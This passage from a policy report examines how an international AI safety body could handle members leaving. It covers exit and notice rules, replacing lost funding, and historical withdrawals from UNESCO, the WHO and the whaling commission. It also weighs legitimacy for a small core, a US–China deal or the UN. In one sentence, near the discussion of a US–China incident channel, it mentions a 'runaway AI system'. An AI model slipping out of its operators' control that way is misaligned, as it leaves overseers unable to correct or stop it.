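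Security treaties often contain no exit clause. In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied a random sample of 142 agreements. According to Helfer's summary, 60 per cent had an exit clause, including almost all the human-rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Governments may be less willing to let a partner leave when its departure could put them in danger, as it might with AI. However, most of the agreements were between only two states, so the sample is a poor guide to large organisations.

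The claim that easy exit attracts members also needs better evidence. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) noted that little was known about how withdrawal provisions affect countries' decisions to join environmental treaties. Helfer suggests that a strict withdrawal clause may improve the membership by keeping out governments that are not serious. That would help a small body of committed states more than one that needs both frontier powers.

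Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it agrees to make leaving harder. Such a state will often demand an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins. If the United States and China both expect to gain power from AI, both may ask for easy exit.

The same exit clause also gives large members more leverage than small ones. The other members of an AI body would lose a useful partner if Kenya left, but they could lose their only influence over most of the leading developers if the United States did. Helfer describes how the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, taking its funding with it, to press them to change, and then rejoined both.

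A powerful outsider can also exploit easy exit rules by pressing members to leave. In the mid-2000s, the European Union told countries applying for membership to end their investment treaties with the United States, although it later accepted amendments instead. The draft American letter about Pax Silica could have put similar pressure on WAICO's members. A long notice period would at least let a small state tell Washington that it could not leave at once.

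### Exit rules for an AI body

An AI body could let most members leave easily and set stricter terms for those whose departure would do the most damage. It might require two years' notice from core members and six months' from ordinary members. During the notice period, the body would have time to replace a core member's money, staff and testing facilities, and the departing state would still have to obey its rules. But a notice period cannot make a government cooperate. The United States gave the WHO notice in January 2025, and within a week officials at the main US public health agency received orders to stop working with the organisation, a year before the exit took effect.

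A departing core member could also use its last two years to obstruct the others. The rules should exclude it from decisions about its own exit, as the European Union did with Britain, and from long-term appointments. Two years is a long commitment in a field that changes this quickly, so a frontier state might refuse a core seat.

Test results need protection for longer than the notice period. Article 70 preserves existing obligations only in general terms, so the founders should state explicitly that former members must keep sensitive results secret and may not pass them to their own developers. Many investment treaties similarly protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. A confidentiality rule would make disclosure illegal, but officials would still remember what they had read, and other states might never discover that a laboratory had used the information.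 The body should therefore share as little dangerous detail as possible from the start.

Temporary suspension could keep a government in the body during a political crisis. The government might suspend one duty for six months while still paying dues and reporting incidents. The Vienna Convention already allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all parties consent, and forbids acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. But suspending training limits for six months may be as bad as a permanent exit. In Gan's model, a secret programme could catch up in less than six months once a pause had lasted two years, and an open one would presumably need no longer. Restoring the limits would not undo that training. Suspension is therefore safer for payments, meetings and routine reports than for limits on development.

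Adjusting quorums and vetoes automatically when a state leaves would prevent the paralysis that follows if its vote is still required. The adjustment should also cover members that have stopped attending. If all 38 signatories joined WAICO, its two-thirds quorum would be 26, so the Council could not meet if 13 members stayed away. The rules could exclude a state from the count after it missed two sessions in a row and include it again when it returned. The remaining members could then still make decisions, but they would gain no authority over the absent state's developers.

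A frontier state's exit could also trigger a review, in which the plenary would meet within, say, sixty days to decide whether the remaining limits still made sense. Under existing law, Article 60 lets members suspend their obligations if another member breaks the treaty in a way that radically changes everyone's position. But a lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so the other frontier state would remain bound while its rival was free to race. A review would give that state an alternative to withdrawing too.

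The review could not guarantee that the remaining frontier state would stay, and the default would matter a great deal. If the limits lapsed unless members renewed them, either frontier state could end the whole agreement by leaving. If the limits continued unless members voted to relax them, the remaining frontier state might not wait for the vote. A compromise would suspend only the limits that depend on both frontier states and continue incident reporting and safety research.

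A simple procedure for rejoining would let a new government quickly reverse its predecessor's decision to leave. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement thirty days after President Biden took office, without renegotiating it. But easy return makes leaving less serious, and it did not prevent the United States from leaving a second time. A state might also leave to come back on better terms. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling. An AI body could readmit former members automatically if they accepted all the current rules and paid part of the dues they had missed. A former core member should have to qualify for its seat again, since its institute may have closed or changed its purpose.

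## What happens to a body after a major state leaves

How well the remaining members can run a body after a major state leaves depends on how many others also leave and whether anyone can replace what that state supplied.

### How often states leave, and whether others follow

Withdrawal from international organisations is rare and has not become more common. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. This is far fewer than Helfer's 1,546 because their count covers only organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings, not treaties in general. They searched mainly news reports, so they may have missed some little-reported exits from obscure bodies. About 90 per cent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal.

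States that leave tend to be losing power and to have drifted away from the other members' policies. Nationalist governments are not systematically more likely to leave. A declining state has a reason to force a confrontation while it still has leverage, whereas a rising one can wait for a stronger position. If frontier AI states follow this pattern, one that expected to grow stronger would stay and bargain. But waiting would hurt it if the body's rules were already holding back its developers.

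Most withdrawals do not lead to others, although the risk is greater when a powerful state leaves. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and eight more states left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. The sequence of exits cannot show whether Britain's departure made membership less worthwhile for the others or all nine governments had the same complaints.

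UNIDO had already survived the loss of the United States, which left in 1996 and had provided a quarter of the budget. The organisation cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Sixteen years later, however, Britain started a second wave of exits.

About half of the states that leave an organisation eventually return. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that other governments and investors may trust a state less after it leaves. Visible harm to a state that left can discourage other members from following.

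### How often organisations die or stop functioning

International organisations close more often than people tend to assume. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. Of these, 61 had a successor and 40 had merged with another body or become part of one. Only about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended without another taking over.

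The organisations that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average. Forty-seven of them, about 8 per cent of all organisations created, lasted less than a decade. If a new body such as WAICO follows the pattern of older organisations, its risk of ending that early is modest.

Technical organisations were less likely to end than economic ones, while security organisations were more likely to end without a successor. In a small example from the First World War, two of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914 ended during the war or in the decade after it, as did both security bodies. An AI body that compared testing methods would resemble the technical bodies, while one that enforced limits on rival powers would be closer to the security bodies.

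The evidence that organisations open to all states live longer is less clear than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's article suggests. The raw figures from the First World War support the article's conclusion, but in its main statistical model, which also accounts for region and size, restricted membership is associated with a lower risk of death. Most open organisations are also global, so the model can hardly separate the effects of the two features.

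An organisation can also survive while doing very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent, or about two in five of those that still existed, were "zombies" with little activity. The organisations that stayed active tended to be those that could attract talented staff and act without constant instructions from members. This is a correlation, and talented people may prefer to join organisations that are already doing well.

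In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with its past record. Members of an AI testing network could compare the number of unreleased models it tested in the two years before a departure with the number in the two years after.

Organisations with large staffs tend to survive longer. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examined 150 organisations that existed between 1815 and 2014, of which 36 died. In its main model for the years after 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had roughly one-ninth the risk of dying that smaller ones had. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. Withdrawal clauses made no clear difference to survival.

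A large secretariat may help an organisation survive by finding compromises, attracting new donors or resisting closure. But states may also give more staff to organisations they already value, and Debre and Dijkstra leave the causal question open. Their measurements could also exaggerate the link between size and survival, because they used staff numbers from the last available year, by which time a failing body might have shrunk, and classed some poorly documented organisations as small. They checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person line in either direction, which makes shrinkage a less likely explanation.

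### Whether a withdrawal kills the organisation

The most direct test is in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* The study covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and tests whether an organisation was more likely to die the year after a member announced its withdrawal. The main model controls for region, purpose, size and the world wars.

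The published coefficients translate into the following risks. A figure of 1 would mean that the withdrawal made no difference.

| Who announced a withdrawal | Relative risk of death in the next year | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | Practically zero | Not meaningful |

The study found no reliable effect of members' withdrawals in general on an organisation's risk of dying, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with either a large increase in risk or a decrease. A founder's withdrawal is associated with about five times the usual risk. Even so, a body that has just lost a founder will very probably survive the next year, because fewer than 1 per cent of organisations die in an average year.

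The founder result may partly reflect organisations that were already failing. Several founders left the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, because members disagreed about its purpose and its relations with France. The same disagreement probably also caused the organisation's end in 1985.

The near-zero relative risk for powerful members is mostly a statistical artefact. It usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such a member announced its withdrawal, not that losing an economically powerful member protects an organisation. Over the longer run, five of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member died. That is a lower rate than for organisations in general, but powerful states may mostly leave bodies that were already sturdy.

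The study also found that organisations lasted longer when the departing state came back. This is hard to interpret because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

The five bodies that ceased to exist are more useful for thinking about AI than the average. Three were commodity organisations, including the International Bauxite Association. Australia, which mined about 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association broke up a few years later, short of money and without its largest producer. Another of the five, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, advised governments on computing. It had a large staff, but Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to rapid change in the field and competition from UNESCO.

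A body is also hard to sustain if the departing state controls the place where the body works. Germany left the international commissions for the Elbe and Oder rivers in 1936, and neither commission met again. The remaining members could not govern navigation on the German stretches of the rivers.

### Replacing the money

If a member pays a share s of the budget, the others together pay 1 − s. To keep the budget the same after that member leaves, they have to pay the whole of it, so their contributions must rise by

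s / (1 − s).

If a member that pays 22 per cent of the budget leaves and the budget stays the same, the other members' dues rise by 0.22/0.78, or 28.2 per cent. If a member that pays 10 per cent leaves instead, they rise by 11.1 per cent. If the second member left because of the increase caused by the first, the remaining members would have to pay 47.1 per cent more than they did originally. Under the UN's scale of dues for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent and China 20 per cent. If both left a body that used the same scale, the other members' dues would rise by 72.4 per cent.

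If the remaining members refuse to pay more, the body has to cover the whole loss by cutting its work. Suppose half of its budget goes on buildings, pensions and other costs it cannot quickly reduce. A 22 per cent budget cut then removes 44 per cent of the money for everything else.

A cap on any one member's share limits how much the others' payments rise when the largest member leaves. The UN lowered its cap from 25 to 22 per cent in 2000. With a cap of 10 per cent, the largest member's departure would raise the others' payments by only 11.1 per cent. But until then they would pay 90 per cent of the budget, which is 15.4 per cent more than the 78 per cent they would pay under the UN's cap. After the departure they pay the whole budget in either case, so a lower cap makes them pay part of the increase earlier and does not remove it. It also lets the richest member pay less than it could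 afford, which may be worth accepting for a body that two rival powers might leave.

A reserve gives the remaining members time to adjust. If they replaced a lost 22 per cent of the budget in four equal yearly steps, the reserve would have to cover three-quarters of the gap in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third, for a total of 33 per cent of one year's budget. Founders could raise that over ten years by adding a little over 3 per cent to annual dues.

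Multi-year pledges make a body's income more predictable, but a government can break a pledge as easily as it can withhold dues. Core members of an AI body could instead pay two years in advance, so that a departing state would already have paid for its notice period.

Some organisations have their own income. The commission that governed the lower Danube from 1856 collected dues from ships and could borrow money, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise helped it survive the First World War. An AI body could charge developers for testing their models. However, most of the fees would come from American and Chinese companies, and the body would have a financial reason to please its customers.

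### The United States and UNESCO

The United States has left UNESCO twice and is about to leave again. It first gave notice in December 1983, complaining about UNESCO's politics, management and rising budgets, and left a year later. It had paid 25 per cent of the regular budget. Britain, which paid about 5 per cent, and Singapore left at the end of 1985. To keep the same budget, the remaining members would have had to pay over 40 per cent more. They mostly accepted a smaller organisation instead, and UNESCO eliminated hundreds of posts.

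Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003. President George W. Bush said UNESCO had been reformed, and it had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in their 2026 brief that the United States was also seeking international support over Iraq. The reforms may have made the American return possible without being the main reason for it.

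During the second break, which began when the United States stopped paying in 2011, UNESCO kept a nominal budget of $653 million for 2014 and 2015 but planned to spend only $507 million. The 22 per cent difference matched the American share. An emergency fund raised some money from other governments but did not fill the gap.

In November 2021, while the United States was not a member, UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation on AI ethics discussed earlier. This shows that a body can agree on AI rules without the country that hosts most of the leading developers, at least when the rules are not binding. The United States rejoined in 2023, partly because the Biden administration did not want the country's absence to give China more influence over global standards.

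The current withdrawal will do less financial damage. The United States provided about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total funding in 2025, and UNESCO said when the withdrawal was announced that it planned no layoffs. Other donors had been giving more since 2018. UNESCO seems to have become less dependent on American money over four decades because of repeated American exits.

### The United States and the World Health Organization

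The WHO had less time to prepare and stood to lose more funding. The United States gave it about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. Most of this was voluntary funding for particular programmes, so the increase in membership dues under the formula would replace only a small part of it.

In May 2025, four months after the American notice of withdrawal, members of the World Health Organization agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, as they had planned before the notice. The remaining members had paid 78 per cent of the dues, so the increase alone brings the total to 93.6 per cent of its former level. China promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, which is roughly a sixth of what the United States had been giving.

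These promises did not prevent large cuts. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In November 2025 it expected to lose more than 2,000 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by mid-2026. Several European governments were also cutting foreign aid, so the American exit was not the only cause.

The political effects were milder. Argentina announced its withdrawal about two weeks after the American notice, but most members stayed. In May 2025 they adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this might not have been possible if the United States had still been taking part. That is plausible but hard to test, since members had been negotiating for more than three years. They also left one of the hardest questions, how countries should share disease samples and the benefits from them, to a later annex.

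Some American cooperation with the WHO continued at a lower level. Scientists from the main US public health agency took part by video in its February 2025 meeting on flu vaccines, despite the order to stop working with it. In January 2026 California joined a WHO network that responds to disease outbreaks. Many frontier AI developers are based in California, so a similar arrangement could keep some technical contact open if the federal government withdrew from an AI safety body. But California could not bind the United States to a treaty, and the federal government could object if the state tried to conduct its own foreign policy.

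A later president could apply to rejoin the WHO, but the organisation would still have to rebuild programmes and hire new specialists, even if all the money came back at once.

### Japan and the International Whaling Commission

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 is closer to an AI case, because the commission lost a state whose conduct it was trying to control. The commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Japan kept hunting under an exception for scientific research and argued for years that the ban should end. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's last proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and resumed commercial whaling the following July.

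Japan had been one of the larger contributors, but losing its money mattered relatively little because the commission has a secretariat of fewer than twenty people and mostly organises meetings and research. It has survived without Japan, although Debre and Dijkstra's results suggest that organisations of that size are less likely to survive.

Japan's catch fell after it left the International Whaling Commission. It had been killing roughly 600 whales a year for research, many of them near Antarctica. It then hunted only in its own waters, with a quota of 383 for 2020. It calculated its quotas with a method the commission's scientists had developed, and it kept taking part in joint whale surveys in the North Pacific. A state can leave a body and still follow some of its practices. But Japan chose these limits itself and can change them without anyone's approval. In 2024 it added fin whales,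 a larger species, to its commercial hunt.

Japan's exit also did less to end the commission's deadlock than some observers had hoped. In 2024 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic received 40 votes in favor and 14 against, just short of the three-quarters it needed. Other pro-whaling members had stayed, so the opponents of whaling still could not pass it.

Japan has not rejoined the International Whaling Commission. Other whaling states have joined and left, including the Netherlands, which left in 1959 and 1970 and returned both times. Its first return followed changes to the commission's whaling policies. If Japan would rejoin only if the ban on commercial whaling ended, the remaining members would have to give up the rule that most of them value above all others to bring it back.

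### The American order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 UN entities and 35 others, and describes them as operating contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the organisations were redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or promoting agendas that conflicted with American interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). The decision followed a review that Trump had ordered in February 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

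The order is less sweeping than the number of bodies on its list suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and coalitions. Some of the UN entries, including the UN University, do not have states as members, so no state can withdraw from them. The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

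IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that, for the UN entities, the order means American agencies should stop taking part or stop paying as far as the law allows. The United States is disengaging from these entities more than formally leaving them. This disengagement is hard to measure because the UN's general budget pays for several of the entities, and the United States was already more than $2 billion behind on its dues to that budget when the year began.

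The clearest early effects were on climate work. The US withdrawal list included the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. On 8 January the US Treasury also withdrew the country from the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in poorer countries, and gave up the US seat on its board. Leaving the climate convention requires a year's notice.

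It is too early to know how many of the 66 bodies will shrink or close. The most relevant one for AI is the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Its inclusion shows that Washington was willing to leave even a fairly technical body with few powers, so an AI body could not assume the US would stay just because it did not regulate. The State Department was still reviewing other organisations in January.

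### What money cannot replace

When a major state leaves, UNESCO and the WHO can ask other members to pay more. If a frontier state left an AI body, the body would also lose access to that state's companies' models, the people who built them and the data centres where they run. For example, if an agency inspected ten frontier developers, six of them American, and the United States left, the agency could inspect only the other four, even if the remaining members paid more.

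The damage would depend on what the body does.

| Type of body | What a frontier state supplies | What the others still have after it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts, and evidence that developers have not published | Published research, and experts who serve as individuals |
| Testing network | Early access to models, and testers who know them well | Shared methods, and models that anyone can buy or download |
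| Standards body | Engineers, and companies that will use the standards | The power to require the standards in their own markets |
| Verification agency | Entry to data centres and developers' records | Satellite images, records of chip sales, and sites in other countries |

A major state's departure would probably harm a scientific panel least. When the US government stopped nominating authors for the IPCC's next report in 2025, American universities formed an alliance to nominate them instead. The two Americans on the UN's AI panel do not need their government's approval to stay. But much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to companies, whereas climate scientists mostly work with public data. An AI panel without American cooperation could still summarise published research, but it might learn about a new danger only after a developer had released the model that posed it.

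The testing network depends more on goodwill between institutes and companies. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain had its own agreements with the companies, so it could in principle continue without the American institute, but the US government could make that difficult by restricting what companies may share abroad. The other institutes would then have to test models after release, through the same service as ordinary customers. They could still find some dangerous abilities, but not in time to warn anyone before the public had access. They might also lose access to versions without safety filters, which help testers find abilities that the filters would hide.

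A Chinese exit would affect a testing network differently, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and foreign institutes can examine those without Beijing's permission. The institutes would still lose contact with the developers and any chance to test models before release. If Beijing does limit foreign access to leading models, the loss would be much larger.

A standards body could keep working if the departing state's companies still wanted to sell in members' markets. American companies take part in the International Organization for Standardization through a private institute, so their engineers would not automatically leave if the US government stayed away. If the companies left too, the remaining members could write stricter standards more easily, but they would have fewer people who knew whether the standards were practical. The largest developers could also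 establish a competing standard just by using it in their products.

An international body can survive with a smaller job, as the International Coffee Organization did. Observers in 1986 thought that it could not run its export quotas without the United States, which bought about a quarter of the world's coffee. Members gave up the quotas in 1989. The United States left in 1993, and the organisation carried on, mainly publishing statistics and holding meetings, until the United States returned in 2005. In a study of survival, the organisation counts as a success, as would an AI body that stopped setting safety limits but kept publishing statistics.

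A verification agency would lose the most, because a state that has left no longer has to admit inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors for good in 2009, and the agency has since had to monitor the country's nuclear sites mainly by satellite. Satellite images can show that a country is building a large data centre, and records of chip sales can suggest how powerful it will be, but neither can show whether the computers are training a dangerous model or doing ordinary commercial work.

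If one frontier state left, the other would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors while its rival admitted none, so a verification agency could lose access to both. Its inspections elsewhere would provide little protection where everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

Members can prepare for some of these losses. Staff on loan from a government usually go home when it leaves, but staff the body employs directly can stay. The body could hire its most important testers itself, although it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. It could sign access agreements with developers as well as with their governments. A company that wants to sell in twenty member countries might keep providing models for testing unless its own government forbids it.

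The body should also keep its test programs and past results on computers that no single member controls, so that the remaining institutes can run the same tests on later models once those models are public. If the founders put research, testing and inspection in departments with separate budgets, a frontier state's exit could stop the inspections without closing the research and testing departments.

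## Legitimacy with a small core or an absent major power

After a major state leaves an AI body, other governments may ignore the body's decisions even if the remaining members preserve its budget, staff and tests. Whether they comply depends partly on the body's legitimacy, the belief that it has the right to decide. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from who takes part, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving the problem. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process.

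### How a small core trades representation for results

A small core group can act quickly and in secret, which may improve its results, especially if its members can restrain developers. But most governments then have little say over rules that affect them. The table compares the extreme case, the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, with the twenty states that launched an appeal for AI oversight in September 2026. The population shares are rough calculations, and the computing shares are based on the expert estimate cited earlier.

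| Group | Share of UN member states | Share of world population | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1% | 21% | About 90% |
| The twenty states | 10% | 6% | Less than 10% |

The twenty represent far more states than the council of two but far fewer people, if one accepts that the American and Chinese governments both speak for their populations. Neither group includes most of the people whom an accident could harm.

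A core group that relies on its results for legitimacy has to prove them, which is difficult in AI safety. If no catastrophe happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the body prevented one or the danger was never that great. Secrecy makes this worse, because the core group asks other states to trust tests they cannot see. Good procedure can help. For example, the core group could publish its reasons, hear any state that a decision affects, and let an outside inspector report to the plenary.

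A body that lacks a frontier state is both less representative and less effective. It may reach decisions more quickly, since one fewer government can hold out for concessions, but those decisions achieve little if the state they were meant to restrain ignores them.

### The UN's count of excluded states

The best-known figures on representation come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published in September 2024. The advisers checked which of the UN's 193 members were parties to seven prominent AI initiatives. They found that 118 states, or 61 per cent, were parties to none, and seven states were parties to all. The initiatives were:

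- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

The seven states in every initiative were the members of the G7. No other state could have been in all of them, because the advisers' selection included a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more informative, but the advisers left out regional and UN initiatives, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly all of the 118 had adopted in 2021. Those states helped write broad principles but were not in the smaller groups that discussed the most capable models.

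The count also predates WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, had never taken part in an AI debate before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The Dialogue lets many of these countries take part in the discussion, but it cannot impose anything on developers.

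### What makes the public accept an international body

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries on different continents. The experiment varied what people read about the procedures and performance of organisations that dealt with the economy, climate or security. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people considered an organisation. A core group therefore cannot count on good results to make up for a closed process, at least with the public. Fewer features affected perceived legitimacy for security and climate organisations than for economic ones, and an AI safety body might resemble the security organisations.

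Governments can also reduce public support for an international body by criticising it. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) presented almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States with praise or criticism of five organisations. Criticism had more effect than praise, and messages from national governments and civil-society groups had more effect than those from the organisations themselves. An AI body could therefore lose support in a frontier state whose government criticised it, and would have trouble regaining that support through its own publicity.

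The evidence on withdrawal is more mixed. Stefanie Walter (2021), in *Brexit Domino?*, used surveys of more than 58,000 people in the other EU countries during Britain's exit talks. People who expected Britain to do well were more willing to see their own country leave than people who expected it to do badly. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people who already dislike the EU have a reason to expect Brexit to succeed. Still, the finding suggests that a frontier state that left an AI body and prospered would encourage others to follow.

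*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) reports a more reassuring result. In experiments in the United States and China, learning that other countries had failed to keep their climate promises did little to reduce people's support for the agreement. But a country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good, whereas if safety from AI depends on the least careful developer, people may be less willing to accept a rival's absence.

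None of these experiments concerned AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that roughly three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. This shows support for the idea of an international body, but people might think differently about one in which their own country had no vote.

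### Starting with willing states

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that others could join. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries. Only Bahrain and Kazakhstan appear to have been among the 118 countries that the UN's advisers had found two years earlier to be party to none of seven non-UN AI governance initiatives.

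The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The appeal is not binding and does not define the capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch.

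France then led the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which six governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society organisations also signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive results made public. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut systems down, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

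Both lists have since grown. Shortly before a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 32 states and the European Commission had backed the September appeal, and 17 states and ten developers had backed the Paris Call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. President Emmanuel Macron gave slightly higher figures for the Paris Call in a message to the summit, citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

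Supporters of starting this way can point out that willing states could begin work immediately. They could build testing institutes, agree on how to report accidents and settle strict rules before reluctant governments join and weaken them, as Downs and colleagues recommended. A later American or Chinese government would then have a working body to join. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows how fast such a group can move. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to agree on a ban, and fourteen months later 122 states signed the treaty, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 eventually joined.

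But the landmine treaty also shows that members may leave when a dangerous neighbour stays outside. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw, mainly because they feared Russia. Three of them helped to launch the September appeal. Their governments presumably support both causes sincerely, but they were unwilling to give up a weapon that a likely attacker kept. A willing state with its own AI developers might make the same choice if China or the United States kept racing.

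The Paris Call also requires very little so far. The French AI safety group CeSIA argues that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), and the French announcement set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The official versions differ on verification, the hardest promise to keep. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the urgent priorities, but the same list in the Canadian version omits it, which may be only an editing slip.

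Giving companies a place beside governments raises another problem of representation. Companies control the models, so their cooperation may improve results. But Guterres complained in Barbados that power was already moving from states to a few companies and people. Governments could address this concern by letting companies advise and sign pledges but letting only states vote.

### Starting with the United States and China

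An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the frontier developers from the first day. Two governments can also bargain more easily than 193, and each can offer the restraint that the other most wants from its rival. In the worked model, the eighteen other states gained more than the two that acted, and gave up nothing. On this view, a long debate about seats and votes would only delay the agreement that everyone needs, and smaller states would care more about being safe than about being consulted.

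Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They were to hold the next exchange by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither government is known to have opened negotiations on limits for its developers.

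An incident channel between two governments needs little wider legitimacy, because it places no duties on anyone else. It could also help everybody by stopping one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. A worldwide ban on large training runs would need more legitimacy, because other governments would have to enforce rules they had not written, and the two governments that wrote those rules could relax them in a private deal over trade or Taiwan.

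An agreement between only two rivals is also fragile. If they quarrelled, no other country would have the standing to keep it going. In a larger body, a member such as Kenya or Germany could at least mediate.

### Starting with the United Nations

The first argument for the UN is that the United States, China and nearly every country that AI could harm are already members, so nobody has to choose whom to admit. "We need a conversation that is global, inclusive and grounded in evidence," Gill argued, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Governments also want to discuss AI. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

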